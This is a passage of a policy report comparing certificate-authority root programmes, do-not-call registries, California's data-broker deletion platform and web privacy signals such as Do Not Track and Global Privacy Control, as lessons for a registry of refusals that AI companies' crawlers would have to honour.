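ICANN's record is weak evidence of whether a non-profit could get AI companies to obey a signal. An internet provider whose resolver ignored .org would soon get complaints from customers, so ICANN doesn't need to punish anyone for ignoring the root zone. An AI company, by contrast, gains training material by ignoring a refusal. Mistakes in a registry of refusals are also harder to notice. A website's owner finds out quickly when its domain name stops working, but a photographer whose refusal disappears from a registry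 may never learn that AI companies have copied the picture. Restoring the entry won't remove the picture from models the companies have already trained.

ICANN's contracts are easier to copy. A permission registry that hires an outside operator could require its consent to any sale of the operator, as ICANN did with .org. It could also open the contract to competitors at the end of each term, which ICANN has not done with .com. AFRINIC's experience suggests that the registry should also set aside money for lawsuits and arrange a replacement operator before it tries to expel a wealthy member.

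## What do certificate authorities show about private lists of trusted parties?

A browser uses a domain name to find a website, but someone who controls the network can send the connection to an impostor. Websites guard against this with a certificate, a signed file that links a domain name to a public key. Certificate authorities issue these files, and every browser uses a list of the authorities it trusts. Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft keep the most important lists. No law gave them this job, so the long history of certificates shows what happens when private organisations run a trust list.

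### How a browser checks a website

When someone opens their bank's website, the bank's server sends its certificate and the intermediate certificate that links it to a root on the browser's list.

| Certificate | What it contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The bank's domain name and public key | The authority, with its intermediate key |
| Intermediate | The public key for the authority's everyday work | The authority, with its root key |
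| Root | The authority's main public key | The authority, with the same root key |

The browser checks that the site's certificate has the right domain name and has not expired, and that the server holds the matching secret key. It uses the intermediate public key to check the signature on the site's certificate, then the root public key to check the signature on the intermediate certificate. Anyone can sign their own key, so the root's own signature proves nothing, and the browser accepts the root only because it is on the list. If a check fails, the browser shows a full-page warning.

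Before issuing a certificate, an authority must check that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to put a particular file on the website. Almost any authority on the list can vouch for any domain, so a bank is exposed to careless authorities it has never dealt with, even if the one it uses is careful. Suppose a list has 60 authorities, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent.

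DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits, and the Dutch government used its certificates for public services. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not tell browser makers. An Iranian Gmail user exposed the problem in late August after Chrome, which had a built-in record of the correct keys for Google's sites, displayed a warning. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days, and it went bankrupt in September.

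### Who keeps the lists

Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each have a root programme, a team that sets conditions for authorities, reads their audit reports and adds or removes roots. Google's policy requires an authority to offer Chrome's users value that exceeds the risk of keeping that authority on the list. Mozilla discusses authorities' failures on a public mailing list and bug tracker. Many Linux systems and programming tools copy Mozilla's list, so its decisions affect much more software than its own browser, Firefox.

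Switching browsers does not always change the list a user relies on. Apple's policies keep Chrome from using Google's list on iPhones, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). EU law now requires Apple to allow other companies' browser engines, but the campaign group Open Web Advocacy wrote in *Let browsers compete on iOS* that no browser maker had yet managed to move its European users to its own engine.

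Authorities and browser makers write common minimum rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association. A rule needs two thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers, so either side can block it. Website owners and users have no vote. The forum's rules matter because root programmes require authorities to follow them, but each programme can add its own.

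### How public logs changed enforcement

After DigiNotar, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Chrome began requiring these timestamps for all new certificates in 2018, and Safari and Firefox now require them too.

A log's operator can add entries but cannot secretly change old ones. Software computes a fingerprint of each entry, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. Anyone who saved an earlier version of that fingerprint can detect a change to the entries it covered. A bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested, although the logs don't prevent false certificates from being issued.

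In 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission. An independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improper certificates in January 2017. Google's investigation started with 127 certificates and grew to at least 30,000, which Symantec's partners had issued without proper supervision. Symantec called Google's account exaggerated and said that only the 127 were faulty. It sold its certificate business to DigiCert for $950 million and a stake in the company, and Chrome phased out Symantec's old certificates in 2018. Without the logs, browser makers would have had to rely much more on Symantec's own account.

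DigiNotar lost its place within days, while Symantec's removal took more than a year because so many websites depended on its certificates. The timestamps have since made it easier to punish a large authority. A browser maker can set a cut-off date and accept only certificates logged before it. The date on the certificate itself would not be enough, because authorities had backdated certificates several times to get around rules, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). The authority loses future sales, but existing customers can keep their certificates until they expire.

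Google used this method against Entrust, with a cut-off of 11 November 2024. It cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, but did not allege that anyone had used an Entrust certificate in an attack. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive telling customers that there had been "no security implications". Entrust later sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

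Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from two more authorities, Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock, after 31 July 2025. Google again cited a pattern of compliance failures. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) lists 行政院, the name of Taiwan's cabinet, among the affected issuers, so an American company's decision extended to certificates issued in the name of a foreign government.

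### The eMudhra failure of 2026

A secret key should be a random number too large to guess. Those at eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, included the numbers 4, 56 and 115. Anyone who worked out one of these keys could have impersonated any website. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports that eMudhra made the keys in April 2025 and that two independent audits missed the flaw.

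A researcher reported eight weak keys on 17 October 2026. Mozilla blocked them in Firefox within three hours, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Google acted the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft a day after that. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that the public certificate logs contained no certificates signed with these keys, so attackers could not have used them against browsers that require log timestamps. Nobody knows whether attackers targeted other software, much of which never checks the logs. Some old devices may keep accepting the keys for years.

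eMudhra announced on 22 October that it would leave the business, which brought in 1 percent of its revenue. Google removed one of its roots and set a cut-off of 16 November for the other. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that its remaining keys were safe. India's technology ministry was investigating but also accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering".

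### Let's Encrypt and free certificates

Until 2015 most website owners had to pay for a certificate and install it by hand, and many did without. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority whose founders included people from Mozilla and EFF, began issuing free certificates that year. Software on the website's server requests each certificate, proves control of the domain and installs it. Let's Encrypt issued its billionth certificate in February 2020. It reported that the share of web pages loaded over an encrypted connection had by then risen to 81 percent, from 58 percent in 2017.

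Let's Encrypt could start quickly only because an established authority, IdenTrust, signed its intermediate certificate. Let's Encrypt's own root did not gain acceptance from all the major root programmes until 2018. A newcomer with no such partner would have waited years for most browsers to accept its certificates, so even a well-run trust list can protect incumbents.

The non-profit depends on donations and sponsorship, and Hansmann thought non-profit status offered the most protection for this kind of funding. Its sponsors have included Google and Mozilla, which also decide whether it stays on their lists of trusted authorities.

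### How certificate lifetimes fell to 47 days

A certificate records who controlled a domain on the day of the check. If the domain changes hands, the former owner may still hold a valid certificate for it. An authority can revoke the certificate, but the revocation doesn't always reach browsers. Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage but require more frequent renewals.

In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of certificates from 825 days to about 13 months. All seven browser makers that voted supported the proposal, but certificate authorities voted 20 to 11 against, with two abstentions, so it failed. Apple then announced that its devices would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days, according to *Apple Limits SSL/TLS Certificate Lifetimes to 398 Days*. Google and Mozilla followed. Authorities had to comply from September 2020 because few customers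 wanted certificates that caused a warning in Safari.

The next vote was on Apple's proposal to gradually reduce the maximum certificate lifetime to 47 days. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstentions. All four browser makers that voted also supported it. Six authorities that had opposed the 2019 proposal, including GlobalSign and GoDaddy, supported this much stricter one. Renewal software had improved by then, but the authorities also knew that Apple could impose the limit without their agreement. The maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

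TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained, warned that website owners who could not automate renewals might give up encryption. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* explains that an expired certificate triggers a much more alarming warning than an unencrypted page does. These owners bear much of the burden of the change.

The two votes support the predictions about consortia. The regulated industry blocked a rule it disliked, and the largest implementers then got their way by acting outside the forum, as they still do. In February 2025 Google ruled that any root on Chrome's list must be used only for websites, not for other purposes such as signing email or software (Ristić, in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*). Seven intermediate certificates at the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional broke this rule, and Chrome stopped accepting new certificates under the authority's root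 after 30 September 2026 (Firmaprofesional, 2026).

Google has also announced that Chrome will reject authorities' keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256, from 15 March 2027. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*, reports that affected websites must replace their certificates by then. The news came barely three months before the deadline. The change also illustrates an argument for short certificate lifetimes, since owners who automate renewals can move to new cryptography more easily.

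### Kazakhstan's interception certificate

In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government-controlled root certificate. Equipment on the network could then present a forged certificate for a site such as Facebook, decrypt the traffic, and re-encrypt it before passing it on. Researchers at the University of Michigan detected interception of at least 37 domains, mostly social media and communication services.

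The government needed people to install the certificate themselves because no major browser had it on its trusted list. It suspended the scheme in August, and Google, Mozilla and Apple then blocked the certificate. When the government tried again in December 2020, those three companies and Microsoft blocked the new certificate within weeks. Browsers normally trust a root certificate that a user has added, and employers rely on this to inspect traffic on office computers. The browser makers overrode users' settings in this case because people had installed the root under pressure.

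### Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation

Under the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identity and signatures, national supervisors approve the providers of "qualified" website certificates, which state the legal identity of a site's owner. Article 45 of the 2024 revision obliges browser makers to recognise these certificates and display the identity. It also bars mandatory requirements on them beyond those in the regulation. Under Article 45a, a browser maker may take measures against a certificate over a substantiated security concern, but must inform the authorities. If the supervisor investigates and does not withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it asks the browser maker to lift the measures.

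Supporters argued that a few American companies should not decide alone which European certificate authorities may operate on the web. National supervisors answer to elected governments, and a certificate authority can challenge their decisions in court. Supporters also wanted people to see which company they were dealing with. Chrome and Firefox showed a verified company name in the address bar until 2019, when they moved it out of sight. Lindsay (2026), who sells qualified certificates, regrets this loss in *Who killed the EV cert?* but concedes that people rarely noticed the name.

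Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the text in November 2023. They feared that any member state could add an authority to the trusted list in every European's browser and use it to intercept traffic across the EU, and that browser makers would struggle to remove it. The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2023) noted that browser makers' requirements were in some respects stricter than the EU's. The cases of DigiNotar and eMudhra support the researchers' doubts about official approval. According to MK's *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*, eMudhra used its credentials from an Indian government programme to win browser makers' trust in 2018.

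The final regulation's preamble protects browser makers' freedom to secure web traffic as they see fit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) repeats this assurance and sets technical standards that apply from 6 January 2027. It allows a qualified certificate to be tied to an ordinary one. A browser could then use the ordinary certificate for encryption, under its maker's own rules, and take only the owner's identity from the qualified one. If browser makers adopt this design, the EU's list will not determine which connections are secure, and the researchers' worst fear is unlikely to come true.

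Article 45a clearly covers an emergency such as eMudhra's weak keys. An authority like Entrust is a harder case, because a pattern of missed deadlines and broken promises may not count as a security concern about particular certificates. The preamble can guide how judges interpret the article but cannot overrule it.

### Guardians or a cartel

Browser makers have mostly done the opposite of a cartel, which restricts competition to raise its members' profits. They helped make basic certificates free, and their strictest rules protect people who could never have checked a certificate authority themselves. Kazakhstan's government had much less success against them than it would have had against a local company.

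There is also little sign that browser makers use removals to punish opponents. Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Firmaprofesional voted against shorter certificate lifetimes in 2019 and later lost Chrome's trust, but eMudhra supported the browser makers in both votes and lost it too. All four removals were based on documented failures.

The browser makers look more like a cartel in how they make rules. A handful of them can overrule a vote, and an authority they remove cannot appeal to an independent panel, as the applicant for the .xxx domain could. Google also owns an authority, Google Trust Services, which competes with the companies Google judges. The browser makers' leniency is hard for outsiders to assess. In March 2020 Let's Encrypt missed the deadline for revoking more than a million certificates after a software error, because it did not want to break the websites that used them. No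 browser maker removed it. Let's Encrypt had reported the error promptly and fixed it, which may fully explain why it was treated differently from Entrust, but the firms that made that judgement included its sponsors.

On balance, browser makers have managed their root lists well, but with too few checks on their power. They have kept their rules strict even though few people choose a browser for its root list, which counts against the prediction that a company will vet less carefully once its users depend on it. But certificate authorities and website owners bear most of the burden of strict rules, while a false certificate harms the browser's own users. An AI company that kept the list of parties whose refusals its crawler must obey would instead gain from leaving names off.

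## What do do-not-call lists show about a registry run by the state?

American telemarketers once ran their own list of people who did not want sales calls. The Direct Marketing Association (DMA), a trade body with about 5,000 member companies, opened its Telephone Preference Service in 1985. The federal government opened a registry for the same purpose in 2003, so comparing the two gives some idea of what state control adds.

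### From the industry's list to a federal registry

Joining the industry's list was free, and more than 3 million people had done so by May 2000, according to the Direct Marketing Association's *Telemarketing Review* (2000). DMA members had to check the list before calling potential customers, while its use was optional for other companies. The DMA covered the costs and complained of a growing deficit.

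The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, already required each company to keep its own list of people who had asked it not to call. People had to repeat the request to every company, and many complained that companies ignored their requests. By August 2002, 27 states had passed do-not-call laws. The FTC proposed a national registry that year and received about 64,000 comments, 44,000 in favour and 15,000 against. One retailer, Gottschalks, sent some 14,700 comments from its customers, of which almost 11,500 supported the registry.

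Chief Marketer's *DMA Files Opposition to Federal Do Not Call List* reports that the Direct Marketing Association (DMA) called a federal list unnecessary and expensive. Some telemarketing firms warned that they might lay off up to half their staff, but offered no supporting analysis. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2003), the FTC praised the DMA's own list but found it seriously flawed because companies joined voluntarily and the DMA could punish only its members.

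The telemarketing industry lost, although Olson's theory suggests it should have won. It put its sales from outbound calls at $274 billion in 2001, while each household lost only some peace and quiet. But people notice a sales call at dinner, and many were angry enough to write to the FTC. Photographers may be harder to mobilise, because they don't notice when crawlers copy their pictures.

The telemarketing industry got the exemption it had asked for most consistently, which lets companies call their existing customers. The FTC's original proposal did not include it. This is weak evidence that the industry captured the FTC, because some customers may want these calls and the others can still tell the company to stop.

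### How the federal registry works

People add a number through the registry's website or by calling a toll-free line from the phone they want to list. The number stays on the registry until its owner deletes it or a phone company disconnects and reassigns it. The FTC sets the rules but hired a contractor, AT&T Government Solutions, to build and operate the system.

Companies that sell by phone must download the registry and remove newly listed numbers from their call lists at least every 31 days. The first five area codes are free. *Telemarketers face $85 per area code* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each further area code has cost $85 a year since 1 October 2026, and that the whole country costs $23,425. The FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) shows that roughly 2,000 organisations a year paid for access between 2021 and 2025, while thousands more used the free options.

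Charities, political fundraisers and survey firms may call listed numbers. A company may also call if the person bought something from it in the past 18 months, made an enquiry in the past three months, or agreed in writing to its calls. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of more than $50,000 per call. The FTC shares enforcement with state officials and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies.

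Telemarketers challenged the registry in court before it took full effect. A judge in Oklahoma ruled in September 2003 that the FTC had no authority to create it, and within days Congress passed a law granting that authority. A judge in Colorado then found that the registry violated the right to free speech because it restricted commercial calls but allowed charitable and political ones, as Mondaq's *Court of Appeals Upholds Constitutionality of National Do Not Call Registry* explains.

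In *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2004), a federal appeals court overturned both rulings. It reasoned that American law protects commercial speech less strongly than political speech, and that the government may address part of a problem without addressing all of it. The court also gave weight to the fact that the registry blocked calls only to people who had chosen to join, so a registry that listed people automatically would have been harder to defend. The court upheld the access fees too, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

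### How much difference state control made

People registered more than 10 million numbers in the state-run registry's first four days, over three times as many entries as the industry's list had gained in 15 years.

| | Industry's list | Federal registry |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Over 3 million people by May 2000 | 57.8 million numbers by March 2004; 258.5 million by September 2025 |
| Cost to the consumer | None | None |
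| Who pays | The DMA | Callers, through fees |
| Who must obey | DMA members | Most companies that sell by phone |
| Penalty | DMA discipline, such as loss of membership | Fines of more than $50,000 per call |

The DMA disputed that the federal list would have wider coverage. It said in 2002 that its own list covered 80 percent of the industry, while the FTC's would cover less than half of telemarketing calls because the agency had no authority over banks, phone companies or charities. The FCC closed much of this gap in 2003 by adopting matching rules for companies under its authority.

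Comparing the federal registry with the industry's list does not isolate the effect of state control, because the federal registry also had legal penalties, far more publicity and online registration. The industry's list served as the official state registry in Maine, Pennsylvania and Wyoming, according to Olshan's *DMA TPS*, so a privately run registry can have legal force.

Britain has tried the same combination on a national scale. Its own Direct Marketing Association, a trade body, set up a Telephone Preference Service in 1997, and the government gave it legal force in 1999. The association continued to run the list under licence. A public regulator, now the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), oversees the list and fines companies that call numbers on it.

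The British list held 17,463,171 numbers in April 2012 (Groom, 2012, *Do not call list nears landmark*). That was more than five times as many as the American industry's list held in 2000, although Britain had less than a quarter of the population. The dates differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that legal force matters more than who operates the list. A trade body may also be a safer choice here than for many other registries, because phone numbers are simple entries that leave the operator little room for judgement.

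British fines have often been small for the number of calls involved. The ICO fined TMAC, which sold emergency alarms, £100,000 for 260,332 calls to listed numbers, or about 38 pence per call (ICO's *TMAC Ltd* (2026)). In August 2026 it fined a seller of nuisance call blockers £190,000 for 758,053 calls, or about 25 pence per call (MLex's *UK company selling nuisance call blockers to elderly fined by data watchdog* (2026)). A 2025 law raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

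The American industry's do-not-call list had little purpose once the federal registry was established. The Direct Marketing Association (DMA) called the list "confusing and duplicative" in 2006 and stopped accepting new names that November, according to Daily Research News Online's *DMA to Scrap Telephone Preference Service* (2006).

There is no sign that any American administration has removed numbers from the federal do-not-call registry to punish opponents. This is weak evidence against the prediction that governments will interfere with the registries they run, because officials would gain almost nothing from tampering with a list of phone numbers.

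### Why illegal robocalls persist

The FTC received 2,618,077 complaints about unwanted calls in the year to September 2025, 26 percent more than the year before but 48 percent fewer than in 2021. About 61 percent concerned robocalls, which play a recorded message. Sales robocalls are illegal without the recipient's written permission, whether or not the number is on the registry. The FTC does not verify complaints, and people may stop complaining if they think it is pointless, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

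Suppose a sales call earns a company $1 on average and an illegal call carries a $50,000 fine. Calling listed numbers is unprofitable if the company expects a fine for more than one call in 50,000. A business with a known name and address therefore has good reason to pay for the registry and follow it, but a fraudster who calls from abroad with a faked number faces almost no risk of a fine, and internet calls cost a fraction of a cent.

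Even known companies may pay much less than the maximum penalty. Citizens Disability, which offered help with disability benefits, agreed to pay $1 million to settle allegations that it had made tens of millions of illegal calls, according to the FTC. The payment came to less than ten cents per alleged call.

The FTC knew in 2003 that companies that ignored do-not-call requests were particularly hard to identify, so it required telemarketers to transmit their caller ID. Fraudsters sent false numbers instead. The FCC has since required phone companies to add digital signatures to calls that travel over internet-based networks. The signatures help investigators trace where a call entered the network. Phone companies must also describe their precautions against robocalls in an FCC database and refuse calls from phone companies that are not listed there.

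The FCC's robocall database is a trust list and, like any other, needs careful checks. In November 2026, 49 attorneys general proposed ways to strengthen it (Law360, *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*). The same month, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, citing scam calls and espionage (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Excluding them may reduce fraud, but the decision shows how easily foreign policy can influence a state-run trust list.

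Even with a do-not-call registry, Americans received more than 29.6 billion scam calls and texts in 2025 and lost $2 billion to them (Megaw, 2026, *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*). A registry of AI refusals would probably have the same weakness, because AI companies with offices and assets might obey it but anonymous crawlers would ignore it.

### Why the FTC rejected a do-not-email list

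In December 2003 Congress asked the FTC to study a similar registry for email. The FTC replied in June 2004 that the registry would not reduce spam, might increase it, and would be impossible to enforce effectively. Spammers could use it as a directory of working addresses, and the agency warned that it would become the "National Do Spam List" (quoted in iTnews, *FTC forgoes anti-spam register*).

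Phone numbers carry less of this risk because a machine can dial every possible number in an area code. Email addresses are much harder to guess, so spammers value a list of real ones. In 2004, senders could also easily disguise their identity, so the FTC would have been largely unable to find those who misused the list.

The FTC considered two other designs, described in Virus Bulletin's *FTC says no to 'Do Not Spam'* (2004). One would have listed whole domains, such as a company's, instead of individual addresses. The other would have required marketers to send their messages through an independent third party, which would deliver them only to people not on the list. This would have kept the list secret, but spammers could have ignored the third party. The FTC concluded that it could not effectively enforce any of the three designs, and recommended setting up a system for verifying senders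 first.

### California's deletion platform

Data brokers collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. On 1 January 2026 California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which lets residents use a single request to tell all registered brokers to delete their data and stop selling it. Brokers have had to act on these requests since 1 August. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) put the number of active brokers at over 600.

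A readable list of everyone who wanted privacy would be valuable to the very companies those people were trying to avoid. DROP therefore gives brokers hashes, which are fingerprints of personal details such as email addresses:

1. A resident proves that they live in California and enters their details.
2. The broker downloads lists of hashes.
3. It puts its own records into a standard format, for example by removing capital letters from email addresses, and hashes them in the same way.
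4. If two hashes match, it deletes the person's data, apart from any that the law exempts.
5. It reports the result to DROP, and repeats the process at least every 45 days.

A one-letter difference produces a different hash, so a misspelt or outdated address will not match. Residents can improve the chance of a match by adding details such as a phone's advertising ID.

Hashing does not fully hide the phone numbers on a list, because there are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers and a broker could hash all of them within minutes to see which are listed. A broker that finds a match for an address in its files also learns that the address probably belongs to a real person. But brokers need an approved account to download the lists, so CalPrivacy knows who has them. The FTC had no such knowledge of spammers in 2004. A register of creative works could use fingerprints in a similar way.

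About 450,000 people had submitted requests through DROP, California's data deletion platform, by August 2026, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. That is just over 1 percent of Californians, although the state had a one-time publicity budget of $7.9 million. By comparison, the federal do-not-call registry holds 28.9 million Californian numbers. DROP is much newer and takes more effort to join, and few people know which brokers hold their data.

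Clym reports that roughly 30 percent of registered brokers had begun processing requests in the first week. The rest had 45 days to start, so they had not necessarily broken the law. A broker that fails to process requests can be fined $200 per person per day, which would total $90 million a day for a broker that ignored all 450,000 requests.

CalPrivacy has also fined brokers for failing to register on time, including a Virginia company that agreed to pay $36,400. Brokers must disclose each year whether they shared data with certain recipients, including developers of generative AI. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that some brokers have supplied false information, which carries a fine of $200 a day even if the error was accidental. Mandatory audits do not begin until January 2028, so CalPrivacy currently relies heavily on brokers' own reports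 of their deletions.

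## What do Do Not Track and consent frameworks show about signals of personal choice?

Someone who joins a do-not-call list states their wishes only once, but on the web the same person may deal with dozens of advertising companies on a single page and face a new consent banner on the next site. Since 2009, engineers, advertisers, Apple and legislators have tried to replace some of these repeated choices with signals that software sends or records for the user.

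### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a header that a browser added to each request it sent to a website:

```
DNT: 1
```

In the Do Not Track signal, a 1 meant that the user preferred not to be tracked, and a 0 meant that they allowed it. A browser was supposed to send neither unless the user had made a choice. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's technical standards, set up a working group on the signal, whose members included browser makers, advertisers and privacy campaigners.

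eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10* describes an early deal. At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade bodies, agreed that its members would honour the signal as long as browsers did not turn it on by default. Microsoft then announced that Internet Explorer 10 would do exactly that in its express setup. The DAA responded that its members could ignore the browser's signal without penalty, because it represented "browser-manufacturer choice". Microsoft cited its own survey, in which 75 percent of PC users wanted the signal on, according to Out-Law News (2012).

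Roy Fielding, who worked at Adobe and co-edited the draft standard, also objected to the default. In September 2012 he changed Apache, the server software behind about 60 percent of websites, to ignore Internet Explorer 10's signal (The Register (2012)). The Apache project disabled his change a month later.

But Fielding disagreed with advertisers about what the signal should mean. The Direct Marketing Association, which had run the American industry's do-not-call list, wanted companies to remain free to collect data for marketing. Fielding replied that this was what users were trying to turn off. In July 2013 the group rejected a proposal from the DAA. As Perkins Coie (2013) explains, the proposal would have limited how long companies could keep the addresses of pages a person visited, but let them keep using interests they presumed the person had, such as travel. The DAA left in September.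 In its resignation letter, Mastria (2013) complained that after two years the group had still not defined "tracking" or decided what effect a user's choice should have. Jonathan Mayer, one of the signal's original designers, had already resigned because he saw no path to agreement.

The dispute over the default was probably not the main reason Do Not Track failed. Microsoft (2015) dropped the default so that websites could no longer argue that the signal did not reflect users' wishes, but most websites still did not honour it. The W3C closed the group in January 2019, citing insufficient deployment. The final text, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), defines tracking but does not specify what a company that receives the signal must do. Apple removed the setting from Safari two months after the group closed, and Mozilla has since removed it from Firefox, according to PPC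 Land.

The W3C group refused to write the advertisers' exception into the standard, but advertisers didn't need to capture the group because they could ignore whatever it decided. This supports the prediction that consortia are exposed to pressure from the companies that have to implement their signals.

### Global Privacy Control

The successor to Do Not Track looks almost the same:

```
Sec-GPC: 1
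```

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a request not to sell or share the user's personal information. It can only express a refusal, since servers must ignore any value other than 1. The W3C is developing this standard too, with editors from Wesleyan University, the browser maker Brave, Consumer Reports and The Washington Post (W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025)).

Global Privacy Control (GPC) differs from Do Not Track mainly in its legal backing. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave residents a right to opt out of the sale of their data before anyone had designed GPC, and California has required businesses to honour the signal since January 2021. The W3C group working on GPC therefore did not have to decide what a refusal meant, a question that had divided the Do Not Track group. About a dozen American states now require businesses to honour such signals, although published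 counts vary.

Under CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a signal is valid if it uses a format that businesses commonly recognise and its provider makes clear that it opts the user out. A business must follow a valid signal even if the user once gave that website permission, but may tell the user about the conflict. On 4 December, CalPrivacy (2026) opened a formal comment period on its proposed changes to the signal rules.

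California's attorney general and CalPrivacy, which also runs the DROP deletion platform, have penalised companies for ignoring GPC. Lowenstein Sandler (2026), Clark Hill's *California Imposes Largest CCPA Fine to Date on Disney* and De La Torre's *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* (2026) describe some of the cases. Most also involved other failures, so the penalties were not solely for ignoring GPC.

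| Company | Date | Penalty | Enforcer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Attorney general | Did not process GPC opt-outs or disclose that it sold data |
| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Attorney general | Set 118 advertising cookies after a user opted out by banner, link and GPC |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | CalPrivacy | Did not honour opt-out signals |
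| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Attorney general | Did not apply opt-outs fully across its services |
| PlayOn Sports | Early 2026 | $1.1 million | CalPrivacy | Did not provide a proper way to opt out of tracking |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 | CalPrivacy | Ignored browser signals, and its "Decline All" button triggered a Meta tracker |

The six penalties add up to about $8.9 million in just over four years. In March 2026 the auditing firm webXray visited 7,634 popular websites from a Californian address with GPC switched on, and 55 percent still set advertising cookies. It estimated the websites' combined liability at $5.8 billion, as PPC Land reports. A cookie doesn't prove an illegal sale, because the advertising company that receives the data may have agreed to restrict its use. Google says it serves only non-personalised advertisements when it receives the signal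 in states with such laws. Even so, a website that ignores GPC seems unlikely to be penalised.

Some failures are accidental. Many websites handle opt-outs with separate consent software, which may load after the advertising code has started collecting data. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that a browser sends GPC with its first request, so the website can react in time. But the GPC header reaches only the companies that the browser contacts directly. A website that later sends the data to Meta from its own server may not pass on the opt-out.

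Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo can send GPC, while Chrome, Safari and Edge have not offered it as a built-in setting. The California Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025 after the governor vetoed an earlier version in 2024, requires browser makers to offer an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. The law doesn't require the signal to be on by default, so it avoids the argument that defeated Microsoft's default, but many people may never find the setting. A similar question about defaults arises when website hosts set AI opt-outs for their customers.

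GPC's link to American law also limits it. In October 2026 a W3C review panel was "satisfied, but with concerns", partly because a design tied to American laws and hard to extend might hold back adoption elsewhere (W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026)). GPC also lets a company use data it collects on its own services, which may favour large platforms over smaller advertising firms that depend on data from other websites.

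### The advertising industry's consent string

European law generally requires a website to get consent before it stores advertising cookies. The advertising industry's answer is the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), which the trade association IAB Europe launched in 2018. It works in four steps:

1. A website installs a consent banner from a consent management platform, a company that IAB Europe has registered.
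2. The visitor accepts or refuses purposes, such as measuring advertisements or building a profile, and sometimes individual companies.
3. The platform encodes the answers in a line of characters called the TC String and stores it on the visitor's device.
4. Advertising companies, which the framework calls vendors, read the string to see whether they may process the visitor's data. They can also pass it along when they auction advertising space.

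IAB Europe defines the purposes, writes the rules, keeps the list of participating vendors and can suspend those that break the rules. Its sister organisation, IAB Tech Lab, maintains the technical format. The visitor never writes or reads the consent string directly. Vendors have to rely on the string because they cannot easily check that the visitor gave the "yes" it records.

Matte, Bielova and Santos tested whether the recorded answers were accurate in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020). Of the 1,426 European websites they found using the framework's banners, 141 recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. They examined 560 websites more closely and found that 27 recorded consent even after the visitor had refused, and 54 percent had at least one suspected violation of the law. A correctly formatted string could therefore give every company that read it a false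 record of consent.

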